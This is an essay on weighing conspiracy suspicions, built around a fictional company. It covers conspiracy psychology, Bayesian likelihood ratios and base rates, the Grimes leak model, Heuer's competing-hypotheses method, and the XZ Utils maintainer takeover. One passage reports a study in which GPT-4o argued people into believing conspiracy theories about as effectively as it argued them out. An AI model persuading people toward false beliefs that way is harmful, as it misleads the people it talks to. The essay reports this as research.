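The chief executive's theory is that a rival won over two directors, briefed a reporter and bought the accounts. Each part makes the story more satisfying, but the whole can't be more probable than its least probable part. The same rule applies to the innocent explanation, in which one director fell ill, another found a better job, and the article and the report happened to be ready in the same week. The conjunction fallacy is a reason to distrust a detailed story, but it can't show which of two detailed stories is true.

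Psychologists can also be misled by patterns in their own data. An influential 2012 study found that the more people agreed that Princess Diana had been murdered, the more they agreed that she had faked her death, and many writers concluded that believers accept contradictory theories. *Just dead not alive* (2023) points out that people who reject both theories could produce most of this correlation, since they give low answers to both questions. *Still very much dead and alive* (Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky, 2026) reopened the question with data from 8,590 people, arguing that earlier tests measured incoherence badly.

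Taken together, studies suggest that psychological factors have a real but modest link to conspiracy belief. Biddlestone and colleagues sorted the proposed motives into needs for knowledge, security and social standing, and found average correlations of 0.14 to 0.16 with conspiracy belief. Effects in experiments were about half as large as in correlational studies. The results also varied so much that a new study of any of the three needs could plausibly find a link in the opposite direction. Poor reasoning ability had one of the stronger links to conspiracy belief, though that may depend on which conspiracy theories researchers ask about.

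### Suspicion inside organizations

Nearly all of this research concerns assassinations, vaccines and governments. The few studies of workplaces are mostly about whether employees suspect their managers, which is the reverse of Aldermere's case.

For *Organizational Conspiracy Beliefs* (2016), Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Reinout de Vries surveyed 193 employees of various organizations. Those who described their boss as despotic, or as absent and passive, were more likely to believe that managers were secretly working together for bad ends. They also felt less secure in their jobs, and the researchers proposed that this insecurity explains the connection. Employees with stronger conspiracy beliefs felt less committed to the organization and more inclined to leave. These findings are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show what causes what. Insecurity may make people suspicious,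 suspicion may make them insecure, or employees may feel both because they have noticed that management really is planning layoffs in secret. The survey did not establish whether any of the suspicions were true.

*Suspicion in the Workplace* (Karen Douglas and Ana Leite, 2017) added experiments to the correlational evidence. Its first study, of 209 people, was again correlational and found that belief in workplace conspiracies went with weaker commitment, lower job satisfaction and a stronger intention to quit. Two experiments, on 119 and 202 people, then varied participants' exposure to conspiracy theories about a workplace. Exposure raised the intention to quit, partly by weakening people's attachment to the organization. This is causal evidence about stated intentions, but not about actual resignations.

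The finding implies that if Aldermere's chief executive tells staff that traitors on the board are working with a rival, some employees may become more willing to leave. Each departure will then look like further evidence of the plot.

### Whether believers respond to facts

Evidence can weaken conspiracy beliefs more than we would expect if those beliefs mainly served emotional needs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, then responded to each person's evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.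 The conversations did not reduce belief in real conspiracies.

In follow-up work, the same researchers varied the model's instructions to find out what persuaded people. The effect largely disappeared when they told it to argue without facts or evidence. So believers were responding to the content of the argument, and a friendly conversation alone was not enough.

People can respond to bad arguments too. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. It raised belief about as well as it lowered it, but raised it much less when the researchers required it to use only accurate information. Specific arguments can change people's minds in either direction, and people don't reliably tell which ones are true.

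Most attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs are less elaborate and achieve less. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis by Lukasz Stasielowicz, in which fact-checking and alternative explanations reduced such beliefs modestly. Telling Aldermere's chief executive that people under pressure imagine plots would probably do little. Notes showing that the reporter began work on the article months before the first resignation might do more, because they address one of the chief executive's own reasons for suspecting a plot.

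### True suspicions that sounded false

In June 1972 Martha Mitchell said that a guard had held her in a California hotel room, and that she had been forcibly sedated, to keep her from talking to reporters about the Watergate burglary. Her husband was running President Nixon's re-election campaign. Nixon's aides portrayed her as a drinker with mental problems, and many people believed them. James McCord, one of the convicted burglars, later supported her account. Psychologists now call it the "Martha Mitchell effect" when a clinician mistakes a true but improbable story for a delusion.

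In the 1960s, some political activists in the United States suspected that the government was infiltrating and undermining their movements. The FBI was doing this through a program called COINTELPRO, as was proven when burglars took files from an FBI office and passed them to the press. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* (Imhoff and Bertlich, 2024) uses this case to argue that psychologists have studied too narrow a range of conspiracy theories. Questionnaires mostly ask about implausible claims, so people who agree with them may be inclined to suspect conspiracies or may simply agree with implausible statements of any kind.

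Researchers wrote fictitious conspiracy theories and had one group of people sort them into plausible and implausible ones. A second group said how strongly they believed each theory and took tests of reasoning. Those who did worse on an analytical thinking test believed more of the implausible theories, but their scores had no relation to belief in the plausible ones. In another study, the researchers gave people evidence for or against a conspiracy as the explanation of an event. People who reasoned poorly were more likely to believe in the conspiracy when the evidence pointed elsewhere, but not when the evidence supported it. The well-replicated link between weak reasoning and conspiracy belief may therefore largely reflect a link between weak reasoning and believing improbable things.

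Imhoff and Bertlich note that people in highly corrupt countries are more inclined to suspect secret plots, and argue that they often have good grounds. Similarly, an employee of a company that has already deceived its auditors has better grounds for suspicion than an employee of one that hasn't, even if both give the same answers on a questionnaire.

Calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" may do less damage than people fear. In experiments with 150 and 802 participants, Michael Wood's *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016) found that the label did not make people believe a claim less. People seem to dismiss true suspicions for more ordinary reasons, because the story is improbable, the person telling it is difficult, or believing it would be inconvenient. The German regulator BaFin, for example, investigated the Financial Times after the newspaper published evidence of deception at Wirecard.

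Suspicious people may also notice some real plots that others miss. Whitson and Galinsky wanted to know whether a lack of control makes people see more real patterns as well as more false ones, but they could not determine this from their test because nearly everyone found the hidden image when there was one.

### Why the origin of a belief does not settle its truth

Even if a psychologist could show that the chief executive's theory came entirely from stress and a dislike of coincidence, the rival might still have bought the accounts. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, and research on conspiracy belief makes it tempting. That research measures average tendencies across hundreds of people, using theories that researchers chose because they were implausible, so it is weak evidence about one theory at one company. *Is it pathological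 to believe conspiracy theories?*, a 2023 philosophy paper, observes that the biases behind such beliefs occur in everyone and that it can sometimes help to consider a hypothesis most people would reject.

A person's psychology affects how much their suspicion counts as evidence. In an invented example, a chief executive suspects a plot in 90% of the crises that involve one and 80% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio of that suspicion is 90/80, or about 1.1, so it should barely change the board's opinion. A finance director who suspects a plot in 50% of real cases and only 10% of the others has a ratio of 5, and the board should take that suspicion much more seriously. Nobody has measured these rates for real executives. The chief executive's suspicion would be evidence against a plot only if the ratio were below 1, which would mean that the chief executive suspected plots less often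 when they were real.

Independent evidence depends less on the temperament of the person who found it. If the chief executive produces a bank record of payments from a rival to both directors, the board needs to check that the record is genuine and that nobody has left out an innocent explanation, and to check carefully if the chief executive is biased. Once it passes, the record is as strong as if the finance director had found it. The directors who dismiss the theory need the same scrutiny. One of them may have known the rival's chairman for twenty years and find the accusation unthinkable, but the friendship is very little evidence about the payments.

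## Base rates and the weight of each clue

Bayes' rule tells an observer how far a clue should change an opinion. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before counting the clue, and they should come from a base rate if there is one. The posterior odds are the odds after counting it. Odds of 1 to 49 are a probability of 1 in 50, or 2%.

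### The odds at Aldermere

Suppose one in fifty crises like Aldermere's involves covert coordination. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The prior odds are then 1 to 49. The 49 covers every case without covert coordination, whether the explanation is common cause, copying, open coordination or chance.

The chief executive points out that the short seller's report appeared within hours of the second resignation. The board's adviser estimates that such close timing occurs in 60% of crises with covert coordination and 30% of those without. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double to 2 to 49. The adviser also notices that the newspaper article and the short seller's report both call the company's accounts "a hall of mirrors". A shared phrase like that seems five times as likely with coordination as without it, so the odds rise to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%.

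A week later, someone finds the phrase in a press release that a shareholder group had published before either the article or the report. The reporter and the short seller could both have read it, so the shared phrase is much less surprising if there was no plot. The adviser lowers the phrase's ratio from 5 to 1.5, and the odds fall to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%.

Then an investigator discovers that a rival company paid the second director shortly before the resignation, and that neither disclosed it. The adviser thinks a search would find such a payment in 25% of crises with covert coordination and in 0.5% of the others, where it might be for consulting work or the sale of a house. Such a finding is therefore 50 times as likely in a crisis with covert coordination, which raises the odds to 150 to 49, or a probability of about 75%.

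Almost all of that increase comes from the payment, which is a strong reason to question the director. But there is still a one in four chance that nobody was secretly coordinating anything. The payment also connects the rival only to that director, and is hardly evidence against the reporter.

The chief executive cannot rule out coincidence just because the timing was unlikely, since a clue can be unlikely without being evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a prosecutor who says that a child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse do so. If 3% of abused children also rock, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

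### Clues that depend on each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the clues are independent, meaning that one clue doesn't make another more probable, whether or not there is coordination. Suppose that, before the press release came to light, the adviser had also found "a hall of mirrors" in a television interview and a bank analyst's note. Giving each of these a ratio of 5 would raise the odds to 250 to 49, a probability of 84%. But people repeat a striking phrase once a newspaper has printed it, even without coordination. If each further use is only 1.2 times as probable with coordination as without it, the correct probability is about 23%.

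A California jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of a 1964 robbery after hearing a calculation with this mistake. A mathematician multiplied the supposed frequencies of features that witnesses had described, including a beard (1 in 10), a mustache (1 in 4) and a yellow convertible (1 in 10), and got 1 in 12 million. But many men with beards also have mustaches, so these features are not independent. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968. It also objected that the individual frequencies had no reliable source.

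Lazic (2026) recommends judging dependent pieces of evidence together in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, and requires that no evidence be counted twice. Aldermere's adviser could treat all appearances of the phrase as a single clue and ask how probable the whole pattern is with and without a plot.

### Choosing the comparison class

The one-in-fifty prior was an assumption, and a different prior can lead to a different decision. The table repeats the example with four priors.

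| Prior probability | After timing and phrase | After the press release is found | After the payment is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 1.5% | 43% |
| 2% | 17% | 6% | 75% |
| 10% | 53% | 25% | 94% |

Sometimes the evidence is strong enough that the exact prior hardly matters. In a Minnesota paternity case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a man had genes that only 1 in 1,121 unrelated men would share. The probability that he was the father exceeds 90% for any prior above about 0.8%, and the mother's testimony alone would justify a higher prior than that. At Aldermere, the clues raise the probability to 90% only if the prior is nearly 6% or higher. The board therefore has to defend its prior or admit that reasonable people could still disagree.

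To choose a prior, the board needs a comparison class, which is a set of earlier cases similar enough to learn from. It could use all listed companies, all companies that lost two directors in a month, or only payment companies with an aggressive rival. A narrower class resembles Aldermere more closely but contains fewer cases, and a rate based on six companies mostly reflects chance. No formula settles the choice, so a sensible approach is to try several defensible classes and see whether the conclusion changes.

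A fact used to define the reference class can't also be used as a clue. If the board looks only at companies where a resignation and a hostile report came within hours of each other, the base rate already reflects the timing, and multiplying by 2 would count the timing twice.

The board also has to decide what counts as a conspiracy. Dentith (2016), in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, argues that claims about how unlikely conspiracies are depend on this definition. Two directors who privately agree to resign in the same week have a secret plan, and such plans are probably fairly common. A rival bribing two directors and a reporter is surely much rarer. The board shouldn't use a prior for the first kind of case to accuse someone of the second.

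Known plots are a biased sample for estimating any of this. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, repeats the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can list all the successfully kept secrets, so nobody knows what share of plots come to light. Counting only exposed plots makes covert coordination look rarer than it is. Collecting cases from news stories about plots makes it look more common, because an ordinary crisis without a plot rarely gets a story. Exposed plots may also have been unusually careless, which would make plots in general look easier to detect than they are.

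### Comparing two rare causes

Often every explanation for a strange event is unlikely, so it is a mistake to reject one because it is rare without checking how rare the others are. Mackor and Prakken, in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio’s of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, discuss Sally Clark, an English mother whose two baby sons died suddenly in 1996 and 1998. A pediatrician put the chance of one unexplained natural death in such a family at about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring treats the deaths as independent, but the same genes or surroundings could have endangered both children. A jury convicted Clark of murder, and a court later overturned the verdict.

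Even with a better figure for two natural deaths, the court would have needed to know how often mothers kill two babies. For illustration, Mackor and Prakken use 1 in 850,000 for two unexplained natural deaths and 1 in 1.7 million for a double murder. Murder is then half as probable as natural death, so if these are the only possibilities, the probability of murder is one third.

An expert can present this calculation in two ways. The first is to report that the deaths are 850,000 times more probable if Clark killed her sons than if she did not, and leave the court to combine this with the tiny prior probability of a double murder. The second is to compare the two rare causes directly, as 1 to 2. Both give the same answer, but Mackor and Prakken recommend the direct comparison because they suspect that the large number misleads people.

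Mackor and Prakken discuss a recent Dutch case in which a couple had 56 parking-lot collisions in 74 months. Prosecutors accused them of causing the crashes for insurance money. A forensic expert reported that the evidence was more than a million times more probable if the couple had a normal accident risk and many of the collisions had a "systematic cause" than if they were extremely bad drivers and every collision was an accident. The report did not mention that the first hypothesis assumed 56 deliberate collisions. Very few drivers would stage that many, so the prior odds should have been very low. The two hypotheses also left out other possibilities, such as drivers of normal ability with very bad luck, so nobody could use them to calculate a probability of guilt. Two courts convicted the couple, and an appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court was pending when Mackor and Prakken wrote. They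 don't claim that the couple are innocent, since witnesses also described the same deliberate-looking method in every collision.

Aldermere's board would make a similar mistake if it considered only a covert campaign and chance as explanations. As calculated earlier, chance alone would produce a cluster like Aldermere's in about 1 company in 2,000 each year. Suppose that covert campaigns produce such a cluster in 1 company in 10,000 each year, and that the discovery of bad bookkeeping does so in 1 in 500. Among 10,000 companies, one cluster would then come from a covert campaign, five from chance and twenty from bad bookkeeping. If the board leaves out bad bookkeeping, it will put the probability of a covert campaign at 1 in 6. If it includes bad bookkeeping, the probability is 1 in 26.

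### A suspected code in bridge

Investigators rarely have numbers as good as those in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (Boonstra and Meester, 2024). The paper's case comes from bridge, where two partners play against another pair and may not secretly tell each other what cards they hold. The European Bridge League accused two leading professionals, Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, of signaling by the way they laid down the first card of a hand. The league alleged that a vertical card meant the player held an ace, king or queen in that suit, and a horizontal card meant he did not. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport set aside the league's penalty against them.

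The data covered 85 opening cards, 45 of them horizontal, and 83 matched the alleged code. Boonstra and Meester compared two hypotheses. If the players used the code and followed it correctly 90% of the time, the probability of the observed sequence is 0.9^83 × 0.1^2. If the direction had nothing to do with their cards, each card had some fixed chance q of being horizontal. Since nobody knows q, they averaged q^45 × (1 − q)^40 over all values of q from 0 to 1. They report a likelihood ratio of about 4 × 10^19 in favor of the code. (Their printed figures actually give about ten times that, which makes no practical difference.)

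Some experts had objected that the accusers found the code by studying these same hands, so the hands could not also count as evidence for it. Boonstra and Meester answer that the prior can account for this. If cheats could have chosen among M useful codes, this particular code gets at least 1/M of the prior probability of cheating. With a thousand such codes and a one in a million prior that the pair cheated at all, the odds are still tens of billions to one in favor of the code. The number of codes is limited because a code has to be helpful and simple enough to use at the table. Someone could invent a very complicated rule afterward to fit all 85 cards, but there are so many such rules that each would have almost no prior probability.

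This is another way to handle patterns that people choose after seeing the data. Aldermere's chief executive could use the ten days as evidence, but only after dividing the prior among all the other combinations of people, phrases and dates that would have looked equally suspicious. Unlike the useful bridge codes, those combinations have no obvious limit.

Even in the bridge case, the ratio rules out only a direction unrelated to the cards. Ruling out an unconscious habit of placing high cards differently would take separate evidence.

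Boonstra and Meester also analyzed the Houston Astros, a baseball team whose players banged on a trash can in 2017 to tell the batter which pitch was coming. Here they could measure the rate of bangs without the scheme, using games early that season, when there were only about 15 per 1,000 pitches. Two games against the New York Yankees gave a likelihood ratio of about 3 × 10^30. Aldermere has far less data than 85 cards or hundreds of pitches, and its likelihood ratios are one adviser's estimates. Writing them down lets other people challenge them but doesn't make them accurate.

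### Whether to distrust conspiracy theories in general

Philosophers disagree about whether claims of conspiracy deserve suspicion as a class or whether each should be judged on its own evidence. Much of the debate goes back to *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999), which examines the theory that a US federal agency knew in advance about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and covered this up.

Keeley observes that conspiracy theories start from "errant data", facts that the official account leaves out or seems to contradict. For example, Timothy McVeigh, the convicted Oklahoma City bomber, drove away in a car without license plates, which seems too foolish for a man who had planned such an attack. Conspiracy theories are attractive because they can explain both the official facts and the errant ones. But some reports about any large event are false, so even a correct theory should not fit all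 of them.

Keeley accepts that conspiracy theories may be impossible to disprove. President Nixon's staff did obstruct the Watergate investigation, and an investigator who gave up at the first contrary evidence would have missed the plot. Keeley objects to a theory that survives while no good evidence for it appears, because its believers have to distrust more and more people. The FBI investigated the bombing and reported no cover-up by the other agency, so believers had to suspect the FBI too. When reporters also found nothing, believers had to suspect them as well. Eventually a believer distrusts so many people and institutions that hardly anyone is left whose word could support any belief, including the conspiracy theory.

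Charles Pigden, in *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, replies that history is full of conspiracies. Plotters nearly always prepare coups in secret, and often assassinations too. Anyone who followed a rule against believing in conspiracies would have to reject much of recorded history. He also denies that many conspiracy theories need as much lying as Keeley supposes. In his view, a bad conspiracy theory is bad because of a specific defect, such as an impossible plot, not because it is a conspiracy theory.

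Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, accepts that a theory becomes more suspicious if people investigate it for years and find nothing. But that doesn't show the theory is false, so it is only a reason to give it low priority until someone has time to look properly. Keeley gave up on the Oklahoma City theory after only four years, and many journalists may have thought the early Watergate stories poorly supported. The philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a moderate version of the opposing view, that conspiracy theories, properly defined, are suspicious from the start and share defects.

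Bayes' rule is compatible with much of what both sides say. Pigden is right that the prior should not be close to zero just because a claim involves a plot. For a coup, it should be close to one. Keeley argues that a particular theory becomes less probable as it comes to involve more people. If Aldermere's auditors find no sign of bribery and the chief executive decides that the rival has bribed them too, the theory now needs another secret participant and is less probable. Lazic makes a similar point with a murder that either one person or six unconnected people might have committed. If the evidence fits both stories equally well, the story with six killers should still be considered less probable because it makes more assumptions. Keeley also lists typical features of unwarranted conspiracy theories, such as contradicting an official account and alleging a sinister purpose, but he concedes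 that Watergate has all of them, so the list alone can't separate bad theories from good ones.

### Missing evidence and leaks

In the Aldermere example, a search finds an undisclosed payment in 25% of crises with covert coordination and 0.5% of crises without it. It therefore finds nothing in 75% of the first group and 99.5% of the second. If the investigator had found no payment, the likelihood ratio would have been 75/99.5, or about 0.75, and the probability of covert coordination would have fallen from 5.8% to 4.4%.

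The chief executive could reply that competent plotters would have hidden the payment. If they always succeeded, the ratio would be 100/99.5, which is practically 1. The failed search would then leave the theory about as likely as before, because a search of an innocent company would almost always find nothing too. The reply also makes the theory less likely to begin with, since plotters who never leave a trace must be rarer than plotters in general. Keeley therefore goes too far in writing that a lack of evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" a theory about people who hide things, since it is at best neutral.

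A gap in the records is stronger evidence if the records ought to exist. If one director's messages are missing only for the week before the resignation, and everyone else's are intact, that gap is more likely if someone had something to hide than if no one did. The board should still check for an innocent cause, such as a broken phone.

People often say that if there had been a plot, someone would have talked. Millson (2020), in *Conspiracy Theories*, notes that an absence of leaks does count against a theory when people have looked for them without success. How much it counts depends on how many people knew. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the probability L that a plot has leaked after t years:

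L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people in the plot, and p is the probability that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Grimes estimated p from three real scandals: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. For the surveillance program, with 30,000 people over six years, p comes to about 4 in a million. He used this estimate, the lowest of the three, so that his model would err toward plots staying secret. At that rate, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA would have had a 95% chance of exposure within four years.

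For a plot of ten people, the same formula gives a 0.004% chance of a leak in one year and 0.04% in ten years. With Grimes's highest estimate of p, which is 60 times larger, the chances are about 0.24% and 2.4%. If a rival, two directors and a few helpers were behind Aldermere's crisis, the model predicts that nobody would have talked by now.

The model has drawn serious criticism. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had used a formula for a constant risk even where the number of plotters shrinks as they die. Some of his curves therefore showed the probability that a plot had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced tφ with the sum of the changing risk over time (an integral). The results for plots of constant size, including those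 given here, did not change. Another reader in the same discussion objected that three scandals with such different values of p can't support a general estimate, and the journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

Hagen points out that all three scandals came to light, so they are little guide to plots that stay secret, and this could make p too high. Grimes admits the possibility. Grimes also counted whole workforces, although far fewer people knew the secrets, and this makes p too low. Hagen adds that counting everyone at NASA exaggerates, perhaps a thousandfold, how many people would have to know about a faked landing. The men who exposed the three scandals were employees who discovered wrongdoing, not plotters who confessed, and a small private plot may have no such bystanders.

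These errors could matter a great deal for a plot of thousands, but much less for one of ten people. If only 300 people knew about the surveillance program instead of 30,000, p would be a hundred times larger, but a plot of ten people would still have only about a 4% chance of leaking in ten years. Aldermere's board should therefore give almost no weight to the fact that nobody has confessed.

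## Comparing rival explanations in intelligence analysis

Bayes' rule requires probabilities, and Aldermere's board has to guess most of them. Intelligence analysts are often in the same position. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed a method for them that can work without numbers. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer (1999) observes that analysts habitually pick the explanation that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop when it does. They overlook that most of the same evidence would also support other explanations.

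### The eight steps

Heuer's method has eight steps:

1. List every reasonable explanation, with help from people who think differently from one another. More than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each explanation. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table (a matrix) with the explanations across the top and the clues down the side. Take one clue at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
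4. Add, reword or merge explanations where the table shows a need. Take out the clues that fit every explanation, but keep a record of them.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove the explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Find the few clues on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or faked.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including those you rejected.
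8. Say in advance which future events would change your mind.

The third step differs most from what people do naturally. Aldermere's chief executive has been reading down only the column for a plot, where everything fits. Reading along the row for angry posts shows that they fit all five explanations of the crisis, so they can't help anyone choose among them. Heuer compares such a clue to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not much about which illness it is. He calls a clue that does separate the explanations "diagnostic". This is the same idea as the likelihood ratio, except that Heuer's method uses a plus or minus sign in place of a number.

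Heuer counts the minuses and largely ignores the pluses because anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable explanation, while a single clue that contradicts an explanation may be enough to reject it. He treats the count only as a rough ranking, since some clues matter more than others, and he insists that the analyst make the decision rather than read it off the table.

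### A column for deception

Heuer wants analysts to keep an unproven explanation, one with no evidence for it, in the table until they can disprove it with positive evidence against it. His main example is deception, because competent deceivers leave little evidence to find. If deception has no column in the table, nobody will compare the clues with it or look for the traces it might leave.

Heuer uses the example of India's 1998 nuclear tests, which took place soon after US intelligence agencies had reported no sign of a coming test. He argues that analysts using the method would have included a column for the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations. They would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see those preparations. That is plausible, but Heuer was writing after the tests, so he already knew which hypothesis to include.

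Another weakness is that the method favors the explanation with the fewest minuses, and the deception column collects few because hardly any clue contradicts a deceiver who can hide or stage evidence. Heuer lets analysts drop deception once a systematic search has found nothing, and he tells them to consider the supposed deceiver's motive, opportunity, means, costs and benefits. This offers some protection, but a chief executive who believes in a plot could still easily fill in the deception column without a single minus. The main reason to doubt many such plots is that they are rare, and the table leaves this out unless someone adds the base rate as a row.

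### The pressure on the XZ Utils maintainer

The case of XZ Utils, a free file-compression program that many Linux systems depend on, shows what such a table can and can't do. Lasse Collin maintained the program almost alone, as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes how he lost control of it. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. In the spring of 2022, two other people, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress. On June 7, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest but had long-term mental health problems. On June 21, Ens said he was sorry to hear it and urged Collin to hand over part of the project.

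By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer, and by the end of the year Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in it that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were using too much processing power, investigated, and reported the backdoor in late March, before it had spread beyond test versions.

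An observer reading the mailing list in June 2022 could have considered three explanations:

- Impatient users: Kumar and Ens are separate people, and each wants a particular improvement.
- Independent pile-on: they are separate people, but one has picked up the other's complaint.
- One operator: the same person or team is writing as Kumar, Ens and Tan in order to put Tan in charge.

In the table below, a plus means the clue fits the explanation and a minus means it fits badly. The scores are judgments.

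| Clue | Impatient users | Independent pile-on | One operator | When it was knowable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Ens were new to the list | + | + | + | 2022 |
| They complained while patches were waiting | + | + | + | 2022 |
| Both called for a new maintainer within two weeks | − | + | + | 2022 |
| Their addresses had left no trace elsewhere online | − | − | + | 2022, but only if someone had searched |
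| Tan, who benefited, planted a backdoor | − | − | + | 2024 |
| More unknown accounts pushed the backdoored version | − | − | + | 2024 |

The missing history does not distinguish Kumar and Ens from other newcomers on the list. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, counted eight newcomers during that phase of the project, compared with 29 people who had been active before it. Six of the eight wrote only during that phase. Even if Kumar and Ens were two of the six, four others did the same, so the clue fits the hypothesis in every column and is removed in step 4.

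The timing is no better. Kumar first complained within days of Tan's sending a patch, which would suit an operator. But the project really was slow, and Collin apologized for it. (A stricter scorer might give "impatient users" a minus here, because a few days is a short time to wait.)

The shared demand for a new maintainer is more useful evidence. Kumar was complaining about a patch and Ens about the Java version, so two unconnected users would more naturally have asked for different things. But Ens could have copied Kumar, who had already made the demand twice in the same discussion, and that explains the overlap just as well as an operator behind both accounts. Kumar's later question about why Tan couldn't approve the patch himself is weaker evidence than it now looks, because Collin had told the list on May 19 that Tan might get a bigger role, before either Kumar or Ens had called for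 a new maintainer.

At the end of June 2022, "impatient users" had one minus and the other two explanations had none, so the table could not distinguish a pile-on from an operator. Base rates favored a pile-on, because unpaid maintainers often hear from rude strangers, while Cox describes the XZ attack as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. A careful observer would have judged a pile-on far more probable but would probably have been wrong.

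The method's last step could still have helped. Someone who kept the third column open could have listed a few quick checks, such as whether the two addresses appeared anywhere else and whether the critics stopped writing once Tan had control. The journalist Brian Krebs looked into the addresses after Freund's discovery, and Cox cites his observation that many of them had never appeared elsewhere, even in leaked data. This is fairly strong evidence of invented identities, although some privacy-minded people do keep a separate address for mailing lists. Silence was a less reliable sign. Kumar stopped writing in June 2022, but Ens returned in March 2024 with detailed questions about the speed of the Java version, which might have come from a real user or from an operator keeping an identity in use.

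The last two rows rely entirely on hindsight. In March 2024 "Hans Jansen", who had earlier supplied a code change that the backdoor relied on, asked the Debian project to adopt the new version. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* reports that two more unknown accounts supported the request within about two days, with addresses that followed the same name-and-number pattern. Whoever was behind Tan seems to have used invented supporters in 2024, which makes it more likely that Kumar and Ens were invented too.

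Securelist also noticed similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages from Tan, Kumar and Ens. Those messages were public in 2022, but similarities are easier to find once you suspect that one person wrote them all. A single operator is now by far the best explanation, though it is still an inference. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts. Securelist left open the possibility that Tan was an honest contributor who was won over in early 2024, and that Kumar and Ens had merely complained.

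### Experimental tests

Intelligence agencies widely adopted Heuer's method before anyone had tested it properly. The best-known test used 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom learned the method in a half-day session and then applied it. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) report different parts of this experiment.

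The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of twelve features was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely answer was the Conda tribe, at 46%, although the Dengo tribe was the largest. Nine of the 25 analysts using the method chose correctly, as did 8 of the 24 others whose answers could be scored. Mandel and colleagues found that the trained analysts were better at recognizing which clues were useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another. A statistical correction helped far more than the training. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%.

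The analysts' written work suggests where the method went wrong. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the base rates (the sizes of the tribes), compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. Nine trained analysts reached a conclusion inconsistent with their own working, compared with none of the 16 untrained analysts whose work allowed the comparison. But 15 trained analysts checked how far their conclusion depended on particular clues, and only one untrained analyst did.

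Mandel and colleagues also object to the scoring rule. In a common version, analysts score each clue from −2 to +2 but add up only the negative scores. Suppose one explanation scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five clues, and another scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second wins with a total of −1 against −2, although almost nothing supports it. Heuer's preference for disproof resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view of science, in which one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But one contrary clue seldom refutes a claim about a single event, such as "a rival paid the director".

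*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) tested the layout of the table on 161 university students and staff. With explanations in columns, as Heuer recommends, 62% chose the answer that people reach by counting only supporting evidence, compared with 39% when explanations were in rows. Putting explanations in rows takes no extra work, so it may be worth doing even on the evidence of one experiment.

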